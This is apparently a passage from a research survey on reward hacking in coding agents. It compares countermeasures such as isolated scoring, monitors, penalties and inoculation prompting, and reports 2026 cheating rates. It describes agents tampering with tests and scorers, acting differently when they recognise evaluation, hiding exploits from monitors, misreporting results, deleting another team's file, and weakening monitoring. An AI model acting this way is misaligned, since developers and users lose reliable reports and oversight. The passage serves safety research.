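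Turner's account of the mechanism holds up better than the prediction, and it may even explain the result. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and a language model already thinks about graders when it sees a test suite, then training on thousands of test suites should strengthen those thoughts. The model would then seek reward because those thoughts were present and useful during training, so developers might prevent this by changing what it thinks about in successful attempts. On Cotra's account, the incentive to seek reward remains as long as any grader can be fooled.

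The two accounts also differ about how an agent behaves when it believes nobody is grading it. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because Højmark and colleagues changed what their models believed a grader rewards but did not convince a model that there was no grader at all. A reward-seeking agent would be hardest to predict in that situation.

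## Countermeasures and what they achieve

An exploit spreads in training when it earns more reward than doing the task as intended, so most countermeasures try to make the exploit fail or reduce the reward it earns. MONA and process rewards, for example, change which steps a reward can reinforce. Other countermeasures limit what the agent learns from the exploits it finds, or change what people tell the agent after deployment. Many of these have reduced gaming in tests, but none has eliminated it.

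### Closing the loopholes

Hidden tests work against special-casing because an agent can't store answers for inputs it has never seen. They help less with detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Hidden tests also don't stop an agent from copying the original repair from the internet, because the copy passes every test the original passes. An agent may also uncover the tests, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted details of them.

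Isolated scoring prevents tampering. The developer copies only the agent's finished code to a clean machine and runs the original tests there, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the result. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for two weaknesses in machine-learning tasks: agents can change the code that computes or reports the score, and they can read held-out data during training. Each attempt starts in a fresh workspace, and the system logs the agent's changes and the files it opens, so a developer can see tampering directly instead of inferring it from a suspicious score. When Thaman restricted access in similar ways, most exploits disappeared with almost no drop in successes. But isolation protects only the scoring, so a program that returns stored answers can still pass the tests.

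Developers can also remove impossible tasks, where the agent can learn only exploits, since no honest attempt can pass. These tasks are especially harmful under GRPO. If one attempt in a group of eight passes an impossible task, its advantage is +2.65, whereas an exploit that passes a solvable task alongside three honest repairs in a group of the same size gets only +1.

The hard part is finding the impossible tasks. Discarding every task that no attempt has passed would remove some that are possible but hard, and would keep impossible tasks that an agent has passed by using an exploit. Auditing the tasks themselves, as the Qwen team did, avoids this problem, although the auditor can also make mistakes.

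### Why patching differs from punishing

A developer who finds an exploit can patch the flaw that makes it work, or leave the flaw and penalise attempts that use it. For example, honest work on the hard bug from the growth model passes 5% of the time, and the exploit passes 90% of the time. A patch reduces the exploit's reward to 0. A penalty depends on a monitor, which in this example recognises the exploit 80% of the time and gives those attempts a reward of −1.

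| Average reward | No remedy | Patch | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exploit, over all attempts that use it | 0.90 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Exploit, when the monitor misses it | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The patch works against every version of the exploit that depends on the same flaw, whether or not anyone notices it. But it hardly discourages the agent from trying, because honest work now earns only 0.05 more than the exploit. With η = 0.1, an exploit used in half of all attempts would take about 780 updates to fall to 2%, compared with about 58 under the penalty. On an impossible task, the patch would not reduce the exploit's use at all, because honest work also earns 0 there.

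Penalising the exploits a monitor detects can teach an agent to hide them rather than stop using them, as the last row of the table shows.

Patching one flaw leaves every other flaw open, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments another exploit soon replaced the one they had forbidden. A monitor that judges whether an attempt respects the task could penalise exploits that nobody has listed. Developers can also use a monitor to find flaws, patch them, and keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward.

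### How accurate a monitor has to be

If the monitor only withholds the reward, so that a detected exploit gets 0, it has to catch more than 94% of exploits on the hard bug for honest attempts to have the higher average reward. With a penalty of −1, catching 45% is enough. But larger penalties also take more reward from honest attempts that are wrongly flagged. If the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts and the penalty is −1, their average reward is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05, which is slightly below 0, so the agent would do better to attempt nothing.

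The Qwen team's monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts it could recognise. Other monitors read the agent's written reasoning. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These monitors have much less evidence to use in the other 28% of episodes, and they may miss exploits in the 72% when the rationale is plausible.

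Rejecting a cheat may also fail to stop it from spreading when agents share their work, since most agents in Vaid's experiments copied even rejected cheats. A developer would have to remove the cheat from the shared record as well as withhold the reward.

### Adding general standards of conduct

Completion rewards don't measure most kinds of bad conduct, so developers add training based on people's preferences or on a constitution, a written set of principles for the model. Some evidence suggests that this training matters. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also concludes that training techniques, "including alignment training", substantially shape this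 behaviour. But comparisons of finished models can't show which technique made the difference.

Later safety training can also make a model behave well only in situations that resemble that training. The evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaves much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave preference-based safety training to models that had learned to exploit their tests. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment then disappeared in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic ones.

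Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but when it was prompted to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, with a rate of 0.41% under the Python prompt, though ordinary evaluations would have shown almost nothing wrong with either model.

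Training the bug-fixing agent on good conduct in agentic tasks addresses the problem more directly than conversational training does, but people or models then have to judge very long attempts.

### Paying for an honest report

An agent that correctly reports that it can't do a task usually gets a reward of 0. The developer could reward the report, but if every report earned 0.2, the agent would do best to give up whenever its chance of passing was below 20%, including on hard bugs that it could have learned to fix.

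A better scheme rewards only correct reports of impossibility. The developer mixes in some tasks known to be impossible and gives a reward of 1 for reporting one of these or passing a task, and 0 for giving up on any other task. Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance that a task is impossible and a 30% chance of passing it if it is possible. Reporting earns 0.1 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent does better to keep working. If it then finds contradictory tests and raises its estimate to 40%, reporting becomes the better choice because it earns 0.4 on average, while trying earns 0.18.

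An exploit that works 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.9 at either stage of this example, far more than an honest report does. Rewarding honest reports is therefore useful only if the checker is hard to exploit.

Trained models seem to take oversight and grading incentives into account. According to *Why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earns points. Training a model under these incentives might have a larger or smaller effect than the model's belief in them.

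### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that it may use exploits. For the bug-fixing agent, the developer might state in the training prompt that any method of passing the tests is acceptable, and remove that statement before people use the agent. This is meant to keep an exploit from affecting the agent's behaviour elsewhere, although the agent can still learn the exploit.

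MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may then strengthen all of it, including deceit and disobedience. If the prompt permits the exploit, an obedient assistant could use it too, so the association no longer applies. By the same reasoning, including the instruction "do not cheat" would be risky when the training checker can be fooled, because every rewarded exploit then also rewards disobedience.

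In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, measured without the inoculation prompt. Anthropic has started using inoculation to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues examined what happens when the prompt, or something like it, is present again.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the 90 answers in an unusual format. When asked their name in that format, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, four never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. With the prompt restored, the models did so almost every time. Inoculation had made the behaviour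 rarer in general but much more reliable in one context. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered it. A differently worded inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, and results varied widely between training runs.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After this training, the model gave misaligned answers even under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

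These experiments used fixed sets of examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences, using models trained under an inoculation prompt to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often they gave misaligned answers to other questions when the prompt was restored:

| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers |
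|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by a model that did not reason first | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by a reasoning model, reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by a reasoning model, reasoning included | 3.1% |

GPT-4.1 also stopped reacting to harmless and opposite versions of the prompt when it learned from its own answers, but this did not clearly help a third model, Qwen3-32B. Reasoning also accounts for only part of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1%, because most of the improvement remained when the training examples left the reasoning out.

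Both differences probably help explain Anthropic's better results. The kind of behaviour may also matter, since exploiting a test is less closely associated with evil than imitating Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and they measured answers to questions rather than conduct in long tasks, so their figures don't predict how often an inoculated coding agent would cheat. But they do identify a plausible danger, which is that a user who writes "just make the tests pass, I don't care how" could unintentionally come close to the inoculation prompt.

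Later work has tried to predict or remove these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This could help developers choose which prompts to test. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts containing an invented word that no user would write by accident. But every tested prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and ordinary English synonyms often did too.

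*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a repair applied after inoculation. The developer restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to reply as it does without the prompt. This training targets a known trigger, so its value depends on how far the effect extends to prompts that nobody anticipated.

### Instructions and permission to give up

People who use an agent can't change its training, but they can tell it not to cheat, with widely varying results. Strict wording nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles in *ImpossibleBench* but made almost no difference to o3 in METR's test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often cheated against instructions, and that small changes in a prompt could considerably affect models' behavior. The paper suggests that heavy training on automatic grading might eventually lead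 a model to act as if every prompt were an instruction to win at all costs.

An instruction may also work only for the exploits it describes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is designed to test this by planting exploits in command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them. A user who can't list the possible exploits has to rely on a general instruction.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop can work better than prohibiting cheating, as it did for GPT-5 on the software projects in *ImpossibleBench*. Similarly, *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less at noughts and crosses and chess against a computer when they had a viable alternative. However, an agent with permission to stop may also stop on tasks it could have finished.

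### Rates in December 2026

The newest models from some companies cheat far less often than others in independent tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It has tested 20 models.

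| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

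The small differences near the top of the table are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. Rates also vary widely among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. The scores don't show which countermeasures, if any, caused these differences. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

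### Two readings of a low rate

A low score could mean that a model rarely cheats anywhere, or that it rarely cheats when it recognises a test. A small experiment from November 2026 gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) used a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

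| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 recognised every Gray Swan scenario as a test, and if the same ratio applied, its 4.1% would correspond to about 20% on tasks it took to be real. This figure is only illustrative, because peralice measured the effect in one environment, where Fable 5.2 was already known to cheat, and called the work very tentative after a couple of days' research. The added line may also have worked as an instruction, since it implies that someone cares how the agent behaves. A line that asks for good conduct without mentioning a test would be a useful control.

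Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in nearly every environment of peralice's own benchmark. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan gave the two models the same score, so their ranking depends on the test. In some runs, Fable 5.2 misreported numbers in its own code in ways that hid what its solution did. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged these runs, but found the misreporting on closer inspection. The model also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task that was not designed to elicit cheating.

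In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's monitoring results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge working from the model's internal activity gave a high score for awareness of being tested in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness affected one of the model's choices, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

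A low cheating rate can be accurate even if the model recognises every test, because the model might behave the same way regardless. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic's constitution asks it of Claude. Developers can check for it by running identical tasks with different cues, some suggesting a test and others suggesting real work, and comparing the cheating rates. If the rates match across many environments, the low rate probably holds outside tests too. A developer with access to the model's weights could also suppress the internal signals of test awareness and see whether cheating increases. This would help with models that ignore what the prompt tells them about testing.

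Records of real use provide another comparison. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of sessions in the SWE-chat collection, for example by declaring unfinished tasks done. In 1.9%, they seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. These figures can't rank models, because each model's sessions were a different, non-random sample. They also measure different behaviour from Gray Swan's figures. But developers could turn tasks from such sessions into tests for the same model. If the model behaved clearly worse in the original sessions than in the tests, a likely explanation would be that it recognised the tests.
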